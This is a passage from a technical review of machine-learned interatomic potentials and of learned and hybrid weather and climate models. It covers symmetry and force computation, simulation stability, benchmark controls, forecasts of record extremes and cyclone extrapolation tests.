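These values are small, but their effect accumulates. If a spring pulls an atom of mass 1 towards the origin with force (−x, −y), adding 0.004 times the swirl gives λ ≈ 0.004. An atom circling anticlockwise at radius 1 has one unit of energy and gains 2π × 0.004 ≈ 0.025 units per lap, or 2.5%. An atom circling clockwise loses energy at the same rate, so its motion dies away while the anticlockwise motion keeps growing.

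### Rotational equivariance

Rotating a water molecule by 90° leaves its energy unchanged and rotates its forces by 90°, so the energy is called invariant under rotation and the forces equivariant. Forces computed as the gradient of an invariant energy are automatically equivariant, but equivariant forces don't necessarily conserve energy. For example, a force that pushes an atom in circles around a fixed point in a plane is equivariant, because rotating the atom's position about that point rotates the force by the same angle. It doesn't conserve energy, because the atom gains energy on every lap. Conversely, if a network's energy depends slightly on orientation, the forces computed from its gradient conserve energy but don't rotate correctly.

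Models of atoms handle rotation in several ways. Invariant networks, such as CHGNet, describe a structure only by distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged. Equivariant networks, such as MACE, use internal vectors and more complex tensors that rotate with the atoms. They combine these through tensor products that preserve this behaviour but require a lot of computation. Unconstrained networks use the coordinates as given and learn about rotation from randomly rotated training structures.

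| Model | Rotations | Forces | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE (MACE-MP version) | Built in | Gradient | 15 million |
| eSEN | Built in | Gradient, after pretraining on direct forces | 30 million |
| UMA | Built in | Gradient, after pretraining on direct forces | 1.4 billion, of which 50 million are active at once |
| EquiformerV2 | Built in | Direct | 86 million |
| Orb | Learned | Direct in v2, either kind in v3 | 25.5 million |
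| PET | Learned | Either kind | 730 million in the largest version |

Computing forces as the gradient of the energy makes a model two to three times slower to run. It also complicates training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* that fitting these forces requires differentiating the energy once to get them and again to update the weights, which doubles both computation and memory.

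### Which symmetries data can teach

*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to build rotational symmetry into these models. Supporters argue that it makes models physically consistent and more accurate when trained on small datasets. Critics reply that unconstrained networks run faster and scale more easily to very large datasets, and that the gain in data efficiency often disappears after accounting for the extra parameters that equivariance adds.

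In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to learn each property. They assume the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (an ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres). An important neighbour 4 ångströms away can sit anywhere on a sphere of area 4π × 4² ≈ 200 square ångströms. Covering this sphere in patches of 0.1 × 0.1 ångström takes about 20,000 rotations.

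| Property | Copies needed per structure |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotation | About 20,000 |
| Translation in a periodic box 10 ångströms wide | About 1 million |
| Relabelling of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 10³² |
| Energy conservation | No set of copies teaches it |

A network can learn rotational symmetry from data because large datasets already contain similar arrangements of atoms in many orientations. It cannot learn translation and relabelling symmetry this way, and nearly all modern potentials have both built in. Energy conservation differs from these symmetries because it relates the derivatives of the forces to one another. Checking it for a 30-atom structure means comparing thousands of pairs of derivatives, which is too slow to do throughout training. A direct-force network can learn it only approximately, from forces on many similar structures.

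The results for PET, which has no built-in rotational symmetry, largely match this estimate. The table compares PET with the equivariant eSEN on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark of predicted crystals. Rotational averaging means running the model on several rotated copies of the input and averaging the predictions. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Model | Crystals correctly judged stable or unstable | Error in heat conduction | Error in relaxed structure |
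|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN, gradient forces | 97.7% | 0.170 | 0.061 |
| PET, gradient forces, averaged | 97.7% | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| PET, gradient forces, not averaged | 97.5% | 0.119 | 0.070 |
| PET, direct forces, averaged | 97.6% | 0.197 | 0.072 |
| PET, direct forces, not averaged | 97.3% | 0.216 | 0.099 |

With gradient forces and rotational averaging, PET matched or beat eSEN on stability, relaxed structures and heat conduction. Without averaging, it did worse than eSEN on the first two but still better on heat conduction. Switching to direct forces hardly affected the stability predictions but raised the error in heat conduction by two thirds, because that property depends on how the forces change as atoms move. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues found this pattern even though direct-force models often had lower test errors. Creed and colleagues note that a direct-force version of Orb-v3 can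 match equivariant networks on similar properties, so the gap varies between models.

On SPICE, a dataset of organic molecules, a smaller PET than the one in the table had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of symmetry, because the PET in the table has 24 times as many parameters as eSEN and the smaller PET trained for three times as many epochs as eSEN.

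Learned symmetry is also slightly inexact, which can change a result qualitatively. Titanium atoms in a body-centred cubic crystal, for example, are in unstable equilibrium at low temperature. An exactly equivariant model predicts zero force on them, so energy minimisation leaves them in place. With PET, small symmetry errors displace the atoms, and minimisation then takes them to a different, more stable crystal structure. This may help in a search for stable materials, but it misleads someone who wanted the original structure. Users can prevent it by removing the force components that break the crystal's symmetry.

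### What direct forces do to a simulation

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti trained two versions of PET on liquid water, one with direct forces and one with gradient forces. The direct-force version had a 28% higher test error, at 24.8 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per ångström against 19.4. The gap was much wider in a simulation of an isolated system, whose energy should stay constant. With gradient forces, the water stayed near its starting temperature. With direct forces, it heated by 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), fast enough to take water from room temperature past its boiling point in about ten picoseconds. Orb, which had not been trained on this dataset, heated the water about ten times faster than that.

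Simulations often include a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady. A local thermostat acts on each atom separately, and a global one rescales all the velocities together. The table shows how far the average temperature was from the 300-kelvin target.

| Model and thermostat | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, direct forces, weak local | +12.8 | +11.2 | +16.2 |
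| PET, direct forces, strong local | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| PET, direct forces, global | +0.3 | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| Orb, direct forces, weak local | +51.0 | +60.4 | +33 |
| Orb, direct forces, strong local | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Orb, direct forces, global | +1.0 | +36.2 | −70 |
| PET, mixed forces, global | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The strong local thermostat fixed the temperature but slowed molecular diffusion about fivefold, so the simulation had to run longer and could not give a correct diffusion rate. The global thermostat left the motion mostly undisturbed but hid a serious error. With Orb, the overall temperature was right to within one degree, while the oxygen atoms were 70 degrees too cold and the hydrogen atoms 36 degrees too hot.

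The last row of the table shows a remedy, which is to use fast direct forces for most steps and apply a correction from gradient forces every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those with gradient forces alone, and the run took only about 20% longer than with direct forces throughout. Direct forces can also shorten training. Pretraining a model on them and then fine-tuning it with gradient forces takes much less time than using gradient forces from the start. eSEN, UMA and the large PET all use this method.

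Computing forces as gradients of the energy doesn't guarantee a stable simulation. Mehdizadeh and Schindler (2025), in *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, describe tests on MLIP Arena, a public benchmark, in which three models failed to complete a one-nanosecond simulation of burning hydrogen. One, an EquiformerV2, predicts forces directly, but the other two, CHGNet and M3GNet, compute them as gradients.

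### Why a small test error isn't enough

At temperature T, a simulation should visit each arrangement of atoms with a probability proportional to exp(−V/k_BT), where V is the arrangement's potential energy and k_BT is the typical thermal energy. If a model's energy is too low by one k_BT per atom for a 100-atom structure that the real material almost never adopts, the model makes that structure e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times too likely. A test set drawn from real configurations won't contain the structure, so the test error will stay tiny.

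In *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, Ananth and Yue (2026) prove that a smooth, energy-conserving potential can match every training energy and force exactly and still have a false energy basin around each training structure. A simulation that starts from the training data stays trapped for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms. In another of their constructions, the potential has a wide false well in a region that the real system hardly visits, and a simulation from any starting point ends up spending nearly all its time there.

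Under further assumptions, the false well can provably persist in models that also have rotational symmetry and a limited interaction range. The error per atom can stay the same as the system grows while the simulated distribution gets worse, which matters because people often train on small systems and simulate large ones. These are worst-case proofs, so they don't show how often trained models have such wells. They do show that if a model is accurate on typical structures and its energy isn't much below the true energy for any structure, its equilibrium distribution will be close to the right one. Some recent potentials include a built-in repulsion between atoms that come too close, but this prevents only one kind of false well.

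### Training data and architecture under distribution shift

Early universal potentials systematically underestimated energies and forces on unfamiliar structures. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) found this error in M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 for surfaces, defects, vibrations and moving ions. Their training data came mostly from atoms near equilibrium, at the bottom of an energy valley, and the models learned valleys that weren't steep enough, so a stretched bond pulled back too weakly. All three models compute forces from the gradient of the energy, which ensures that energy is conserved but not that the valley has the right steepness. Because the error was so regular, fine-tuning on a single additional data point corrected much of it. The OMat24 dataset addresses the cause by including many distorted, high-energy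 structures.

Mehdizadeh and Schindler measured how much the training data matter with cleavage energy, the energy needed to split a crystal along a plane. They computed it as

(E_slab − n E_bulk) / 2A,

where E_slab is the energy of a thin slab, n is the number of bulk units it contains, E_bulk is the energy of each unit and A is the area of one face. They tested 19 models on 36,718 surfaces of metallic compounds, and none of the models had trained on cleavage energies. The best ones, trained on OMat24, had average errors below 6% and picked the most stable surface in 87% of cases.

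Architecture mattered far less than training data. Some models were about as accurate as complex transformers while running 10 to 100 times faster.

*Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems* (Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to holding the architecture fixed. It tests how well several versions of MACE predict the volume per atom in crystals of pure elements. The version trained on OMat24 was among the best for transition metals but did worse on alkali metals, such as sodium, than a version trained on about 24,000 structures of pure elements. The smaller dataset more closely resembled the test crystals, which gave that version an advantage.

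In *Understanding and mitigating distribution shifts for universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025, *Digital Discovery*), Kreiman and Krishnapriyan found that scale and symmetry did not prevent higher errors on unfamiliar structures. They tested four large models, including two versions of MACE and an EquiformerV2 trained on more than 100 million structures. Force errors were 2 to 10 times larger on structures with unusual forces, sizes or patterns of neighbouring atoms. The paper counted anything more than one standard deviation from the training average as unusual, which for a bell-shaped distribution includes about a third of the training data. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply even under mild shifts.

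Kreiman and Krishnapriyan also propose two ways to adapt a model to an unfamiliar structure without new DFT calculations. One changes the distance within which the network counts atoms as neighbours, so that the pattern of connections looks more like those in training. The other, test-time training, briefly trains part of the network to match a fast, approximate physical formula on the new structure. They found that a network trained on aspirin, benzene and uracil could stably simulate naphthalene and toluene only after test-time training.

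### From bulk crystals to atomic wires

Changing the shape of a material can be as hard for a model as changing its chemistry. When two joined grains of zirconia (ZrO₂) pull apart, the neck between them thins to a wire of single atoms. In *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder (2026) computed DFT data for zirconia bulk crystals, slabs, particles, necks and wires, then tested 26 pretrained models on them without further training. The average force error was about 400 meV per ångström. Orb-v3, which has no built-in rotational equivariance, had the lowest error, 197 meV per ångström, but this is still too high for reliable simulations. Errors were largest in necks and wires, where atoms have few neighbours. The dataset excluded all structures with very large forces, so errors would probably be larger over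 the full process.

Fine-tuning on one shape improved predictions for that shape but often worsened them for others, while fine-tuning on a mixture of shapes reduced errors for all of them. The models with the lowest average errors were not always the best at predicting stiffness, vibrations or the behaviour of a stretched neck.

How researchers collect fine-tuning data also matters. In *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, Wong and Yang (2026) adapted a MACE model, pretrained on solid crystals, to a liquid containing dissolved cobalt and lithium. They first took 50 structures from simulations run with the original model, computed DFT energies and forces for them, and fine-tuned once. In a second approach, they fine-tuned after each short simulation and used the improved model to generate the next structures, until they had 50.

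The two final models had almost the same force error, but the energy error was 10.2 meV per atom with the first approach and 5.8 with the second. Simulations with the first model also produced chemical reactions that don't occur. The original model had sampled the wrong structures because its forces were weak, so data from it alone couldn't fully correct the problem.

### An alloy benchmark and its controls

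Differences between models can also come from the benchmark. Hart and Pursley (*How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, October 2026) tested 14 models on 1.45 million ordered alloys from AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the models had trained on. They compared formation energies, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements.

Two DFT databases, AFLOW and Alexandria, differed by 5.8 meV per atom on a typical structure and by 16.4 meV per atom on average, even with the largest disagreements excluded. Benchmarks against AFLOW therefore can't meaningfully distinguish models whose errors are much smaller than these differences.

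| Model or group | Average error, meV per atom |
|---|---|
| EquiformerV2 | 18.3 |
| eSEN | 25.5 |
| Other models trained mainly on OMat24, including MACE, UMA and Orb-v3 | 28 to 36 |
| MACE trained on two smaller datasets | 33 |
| MatterSim | 52 |
| M3GNet | 63 |
| CHGNet | 127 |

EquiformerV2's lead of 7 meV per atom was mostly an artefact of its direct forces. Each model was supposed to move the atoms of every alloy to the positions it predicted to be stable before giving an energy. EquiformerV2's separate force output predicted almost no force at AFLOW's positions, so its atoms hardly moved, while the other models' atoms drifted, which added error. When Hart and Pursley scored the models on the same positions, the lead shrank to 0.4 meV per atom. Similar controls, each changing one suspected cause and holding the rest fixed, explained two other sets of apparent failures. One set numbered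 in the thousands and came largely from faulty AFLOW entries.

After these controls, most models trained on OMat24 still differ clearly in ranking from most trained on older datasets, but equivariant and unconstrained designs differ only slightly. The test is fairly easy, however, because it covers ordered metals near equilibrium and every model starts from the correct structure.

### Rejecting unreliable predictions

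Wong and Yang use a measure called the Q-residual to judge when a model may be unreliable. They summarise the atomic surroundings in the training data by a few main directions of variation, then calculate how much of a new structure those directions fail to describe. A large residual is a sign that the model is extrapolating. The method requires no second model or DFT calculation.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Active rejection enables reliable generalization of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, instead compare the predictions of several models. They wanted training data from r²SCAN, a more accurate but slower form of DFT, for far more structures than they could feasibly calculate. They first calculated r²SCAN energies and forces for about 18,000 varied structures and ran ten pretrained potentials on the same structures. They counted a prediction as acceptable if its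 energy was within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the r²SCAN value and its largest force error was below 1 electronvolt per ångström.

They then trained a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to estimate the probability that a prediction is acceptable. Its inputs are a description of the structure, which potential made the prediction and how much the potentials disagree. For a new structure, the method uses the prediction with the highest estimated probability of being acceptable, or rejects the structure if that probability is below a set threshold. Rejections are most common when the potentials disagree strongly, though the classifier can also learn that one potential is reliable for a given kind of structure when the others are not.

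| Number of potentials | Structures accepted | Accepted predictions that met the standard | Badly wrong structures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5% | 90.2% | 49 |
| 3 | 79.7% | 91.4% | 22 |
| 5 | 77.4% | 92.8% | 3 |
| 8 | 79.7% | 90.9% | 20 |

Five potentials worked best because the weaker ones in the larger group added misleading disagreement. The method produced 2.89 million labelled structures, with true r²SCAN calculations for only 0.2% of the candidates. A CHGNet pretrained on these labels completed simulations in which structures collapsed with the ordinary version.

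Even with five potentials, about one accepted prediction in fourteen did not meet the standard. Agreement is also weak evidence when models share a bias. For example, several potentials trained on near-equilibrium data could all predict forces that are too weak. The classifier can correct for this only where it has true answers to learn from, and it learned mostly from bulk crystals, so its confidence would be unreliable for an atomic wire.

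## Weather and climate models, learned and hybrid

Learned weather models compete every day with physics-based models that already work well. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations for its motion, heat and moisture. Learned models train mostly on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physics-based model. The most widely used reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Even a learned model with no built-in equations therefore trains on data that a physics-based model helped to produce.

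### Forecasters that learn from past weather

GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts the atmosphere's state six hours ahead from its present state and its state six hours earlier. Repeating this step gives a ten-day forecast. Its network passes information along short and long links between points on a global mesh, so distant weather can affect a prediction within a single step. Training minimises the squared error, and the design contains no equation of motion or conservation law.

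Microsoft's Aurora comes closer to the usual meaning of a foundation model. Its developers pretrained one network on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it for other tasks, such as forecasting air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclone tracks.

NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 has the geometry of the sphere built in. Weather data usually come on a grid of latitudes and longitudes. Quarter-degree cells on this grid are about 28 kilometres wide at the equator but about 5 kilometres wide at 80° north, so the same storm covers many more cells near the pole. An ordinary image network treats all cells as equal squares, whereas FourCastNet 3 uses filters defined on the sphere. This resembles the rotational equivariance of some models of atoms, but weather has less symmetry than a molecule because the Earth spins and has continents. The network therefore also needs inputs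 such as terrain.

*FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that its model is more accurate than leading conventional ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and 8 to 60 times faster. The model's forecasts keep a realistic amount of fine detail for up to 60 days. Its training also differs from that of its competitors, so these comparisons don't show how much the spherical filters contribute.

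### One time step of a hybrid model

Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, combined a solver with a network in a model called NeuralGCM. Its grid boxes are roughly 70 to 280 kilometres wide, depending on the version. This is fine enough for large-scale winds but much too coarse for clouds and turbulence. Conventional models have the same problem and estimate these small-scale effects with hand-tuned formulas. NeuralGCM keeps the solver and replaces the formulas with a network:

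dX/dt = solver(X) + network(X, S)

Here X is the state of the atmosphere (winds, temperature, moisture and surface pressure), and S represents outside conditions such as sunlight, sea-surface temperature and sea ice.

In each time step, the solver first uses the equations of motion to calculate how winds, pressure differences and the Earth's rotation are changing each variable. A cold wind might be cooling one box by 0.3 degrees an hour, for example. The network then takes the vertical column of air that contains the box and estimates the effects the solver can't resolve, such as condensation in clouds, which might be warming the box by 0.1 degrees an hour. Finally, the model adds the two rates and moves the state forward by a few minutes. With a six-minute step, the box cools by 0.02 degrees.

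In NeuralGCM, the network treats each column of the atmosphere separately, so only the solver moves air, heat and moisture between columns. A pendulum model can be split the same way, with a solver computing gravity and a network supplying the air drag. During training, the combined model simulates up to five days, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights by differentiating through the solver. NeuralGCM runs its solver in every forecast, unlike a surrogate trained with a solver, which needs the solver only during training.

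### Emulators that learn which regions drive which

Causal emulators have a different kind of structure, a graph showing which parts of the climate system influence which others. For example, a warm tropical Pacific during El Niño changes rainfall and temperature on several continents over the following months.

The method in *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (2025) learns such a graph from the output of climate models. It first compresses each climate map into a limited number of hidden variables. It assumes that each grid point depends on just one hidden variable (single-parent decoding), so each variable stands for a set of locations. It then learns which earlier hidden variables affect each one at the next time step. To make a forecast, it draws many candidates for the next state and uses a Bayesian filter to weight them by plausibility, which helps keep long rollouts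 stable.

With the graph, a researcher can ask what would have happened if the Pacific had been cooler, by setting its variable to a new value and following the effects along the arrows. An ordinary forecasting model can also be run on an altered map, but it may have learned only correlations, like the one between a barometer and the weather. The causal answer depends on the learned graph being right. The single-parent assumption is wrong if a location responds to several drivers, but the method can't recover a causal structure without it.

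The developers say the causal structure helps the emulator generalise to unseen climate scenarios. However, the emulator doesn't yet include human emissions or the links between climate variables, both of which it would need for realistic emission scenarios. Its global average temperature also shows rapid fluctuations, which the developers attribute partly to the large number of hidden variables.

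### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned forecasters can predict unprecedented weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, which Dumé (2026) covered for *Physics World* in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*. For every location and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures two metres above the ground and the strongest wind at ten metres in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the training period of most of the learned models. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 cases of heat beyond these records, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind. These cases are not independent, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring grid cells.

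Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models did better than HRES on wind. In record-breaking cases, HRES had the lowest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues infer that the learned models' predictions have a soft cap near the most extreme value in training, while physical equations have no such limit.

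They scored the main learned models against ERA5 and scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere from which HRES starts. This is standard practice, but a record in one dataset is often not a record in the other. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, ran a similar comparison on a coarser grid and scored every model against the same reference. The table gives the root mean square error of two-day forecasts for 2020, in degrees for temperature and metres per second for wind.

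| Cases | Reference | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures | ERA5 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| All temperatures | ECMWF analysis | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Heat records | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat records | ECMWF analysis | 1.16 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 1.90 |
| Cold records | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold records | ECMWF analysis | 1.38 | 1.77 | 1.86 | 1.68 |
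| Wind records | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind records | ECMWF analysis | 1.01 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 1.48 |

For temperature, the models' ranking reverses when the reference changes, both on ordinary days and for records. HRES had the lowest error against both references only for wind records. Zhang and colleagues had also scored HRES and two operational learned models against the ECMWF analysis, and HRES did best, in agreement with the table's rows for that reference.

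A learned forecaster can also underpredict records without any cap. Suppose that, given today's weather, the temperature in two days is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees, and the record is 40. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 40, which will be 2 degrees too low on the days that reach 42 and 2 degrees too high on the others. If a test keeps only record-breaking days, the model will always predict too little, even though its forecast minimises expected squared error. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, for any one forecast situation, this bias stays the same or grows as the test moves to more extreme records. HRES is a single simulation, so it would predict something close to 38 or 42, not the average.

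Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection. They repeated the test on cases where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' version of this check, the winner on heat again depended on the reference. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) instead recalibrates every model's forecasts in the same statistical way before scoring them. After recalibration, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. Their raw predictions were too muted but still contained useful information about when an extreme was likely.

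The three models are also no longer the best available. The Uppsala researcher Leonardo Olivetti describes them as an older generation in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). Newer learned models avoid averaging by producing an ensemble of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022.

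Measured against the ECMWF analysis, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based share to 9% to 16%, so much of the gap came from a correctable error. The learned models still had better Brier scores, which penalise both missed records and false alarms. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected physics-based ensemble's score by 24%, WeatherGen by 21% and the corrected ensemble by 14%. The physics-based ensemble sometimes did better when measured against ERA5, but the learned models again did better against readings from 5,778 weather stations.

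Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on records from the same year. When scored against ERA5, all four beat the physics-based ensemble at the record threshold for heat and cold, and their advantage on heat grew as the threshold rose further above the record. But only 28 cases exceeded a heat record by more than two standard deviations, and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. For WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts at the heat-record threshold, about 99% of the improvement came from cases in which no record was broken. Results for wind were mixed, and GenCast-mini, a lightweight model, did 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead.

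These results weaken the claim that learned models can't forecast beyond local records. They provide less evidence about whether the models can extrapolate beyond their training data, because a record temperature in London may be an ordinary summer temperature in Madrid, and the network has trained on both places.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

A more direct test of extrapolation is to control which events a network has seen. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this for tropical cyclones, using FourCastNet, an early predecessor of FourCastNet 3. Air pressure at sea level falls as a cyclone strengthens, so they removed every training sample with a tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly Categories 3 to 5. As a control, they trained another version on the same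 amount of data that included the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones, whose pressures fell below about 970 hectopascals.

The control and the version trained on all the data predicted the storms' strengthening fairly well, though they underestimated it somewhat. The version trained without strong storms predicted pressures that barely went below 980 hectopascals. When its forecast started from a storm stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet its forecasts of global weather and of storm tracks were about as good as the others', so standard scores would not have revealed the problem.

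The network's training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. The two kinds of storm also differ in how pressure relates to wind, and the network didn't apply what it had learned from storms outside the tropics to tropical cyclones.

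The network's skill at predicting strong cyclones did transfer between oceans. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data only for the western Pacific, the network still predicted strengthening for every test storm there. For 3 of the 13 storms, it did about as well as the version trained on the full data. A version trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better in that ocean than the one trained without strong tropical cyclones from anywhere.

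The researchers also checked a physical balance. Above the layer near the surface where friction matters, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

The left side is the inward push of pressure, where Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the centre and g is the gravitational acceleration. On the right, V is the speed of the circling wind, and f accounts for the Earth's rotation. Cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this equation at all distances, but FourCastNet's forecasts break it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. Even the version trained on all the data broke it, though that version predicted strong cyclones fairly well, so the broken balance alone can't explain the failure on unseen storms.

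Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found a similar transfer between regions for rain. In April 2024, a storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, nearly twice the area's maximum of 33 millimetres in the training data. GraphCast predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. To find out why, the team fine-tuned it on data in which they had capped the rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimetres per 12 hours, leaving Dubai's data unchanged. The forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, although the predicted winds and pressure pattern stayed accurate.

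The team concludes that GraphCast had learned from stronger storms in other places, which they call translocation, rather than from weaker storms near Dubai. Capping the data is a harsher test than removing storms, because even a network able to extrapolate might learn the cap as a real upper limit. But the Dubai result agrees with the cyclone experiment, where the researchers removed the storms altogether.

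Rarity is only one reason for weak predictions. GraphCast's training data contained storms with up to 126 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, but for five later storms of about 90 to 100 millimetres, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail, a tendency known as spectral bias. Training on squared error makes this worse, because a sharp rainstorm predicted slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the rain fell and once where it was forecast. FuXi's five-day forecast for Dubai peaked at about 25 millimetres, but its one-day forecast reached 44, so smoothing at longer lead times explains much of its shortfall.

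Better training data have since improved cyclone forecasts. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as on analyses of the global atmosphere. It predicts a cyclone's track more than a day further ahead than the best global models can at the same accuracy. It also predicts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based hurricane model. It has run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it.

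*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three other learned models on 178 cyclones. The two operational models outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by more near cyclones than across the globe as a whole. Such results are compatible with the removal experiment because they show that learned models can predict strong cyclones well when their training includes comparable storms.

### Simulations lasting decades

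A climate simulation has to produce realistic statistics over many years, but most learned climate models train on forecasts of only a few days. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a learned emulator that advances in six-hour steps. The version trained on ERA5 takes sea-surface temperature, sea ice, incoming sunlight and the global average carbon dioxide level as inputs (*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2*, 2025). ACE2 corrects its output to conserve the global mass of dry air and moisture exactly, which makes it less purely data-driven than GraphCast.

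The hybrid design doesn't remove the need for such corrections. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) ran NeuralGCM with a filter on global average surface pressure, which measures the total mass of the air. A solver inside the model doesn't guarantee stability either. When Kochkov and colleagues ran a coarse version of NeuralGCM for 40 years from 37 starting dates, 22 of the runs stayed stable throughout. In shorter forecasts, NeuralGCM matched ERA5's balance between pressure differences and the Earth's rotation more closely than GraphCast did, though HRES was slightly closer still.

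Long simulations also need to represent slow processes that barely affect next week's forecast. One is land memory, the tendency of a dry, hot spell to persist because dry soil has little water to evaporate and cool the air. The November 2026 comparison found that ACE2 emulators reproduced the temperature extremes of their training data but lost land memory. ACE2 has no separate land model, only the temperature of the land surface. In a check at a height of about 1.5 kilometres, NeuralGCM had more land memory in summer than the ERA5-trained ACE2.

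In *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), the learned and hybrid designs both reproduced the large-scale waves of the tropical atmosphere. Both struggled with the timing of the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which the winds high above the equator reverse direction over a cycle of about 28 months. Keeping the equations for large-scale flow, as the hybrid design does, was therefore not enough to get this cycle right.

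### Warmer climates

Reproducing past climate is only weak evidence that a model will be accurate in a warmer one. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) sets out a common test in which learned and hybrid models simulate the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given observed sea-surface temperatures. Several models reproduced the atmosphere's main features and its response to El Niño. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review, calls such tests necessary but insufficient, because a climate model must also respond correctly to conditions outside its training data.

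Learned weather models seem to carry over to warmer climates best in short forecasts. In their cyclone study, Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and colleagues, who started learned models from simulated weather in a climate 2.9 degrees warmer. The forecasts remained skilful, but two of the three models drifted towards the cooler climate of their training data. A forecast of a few days leaves little time for this drift, but it would accumulate over a simulation of decades.

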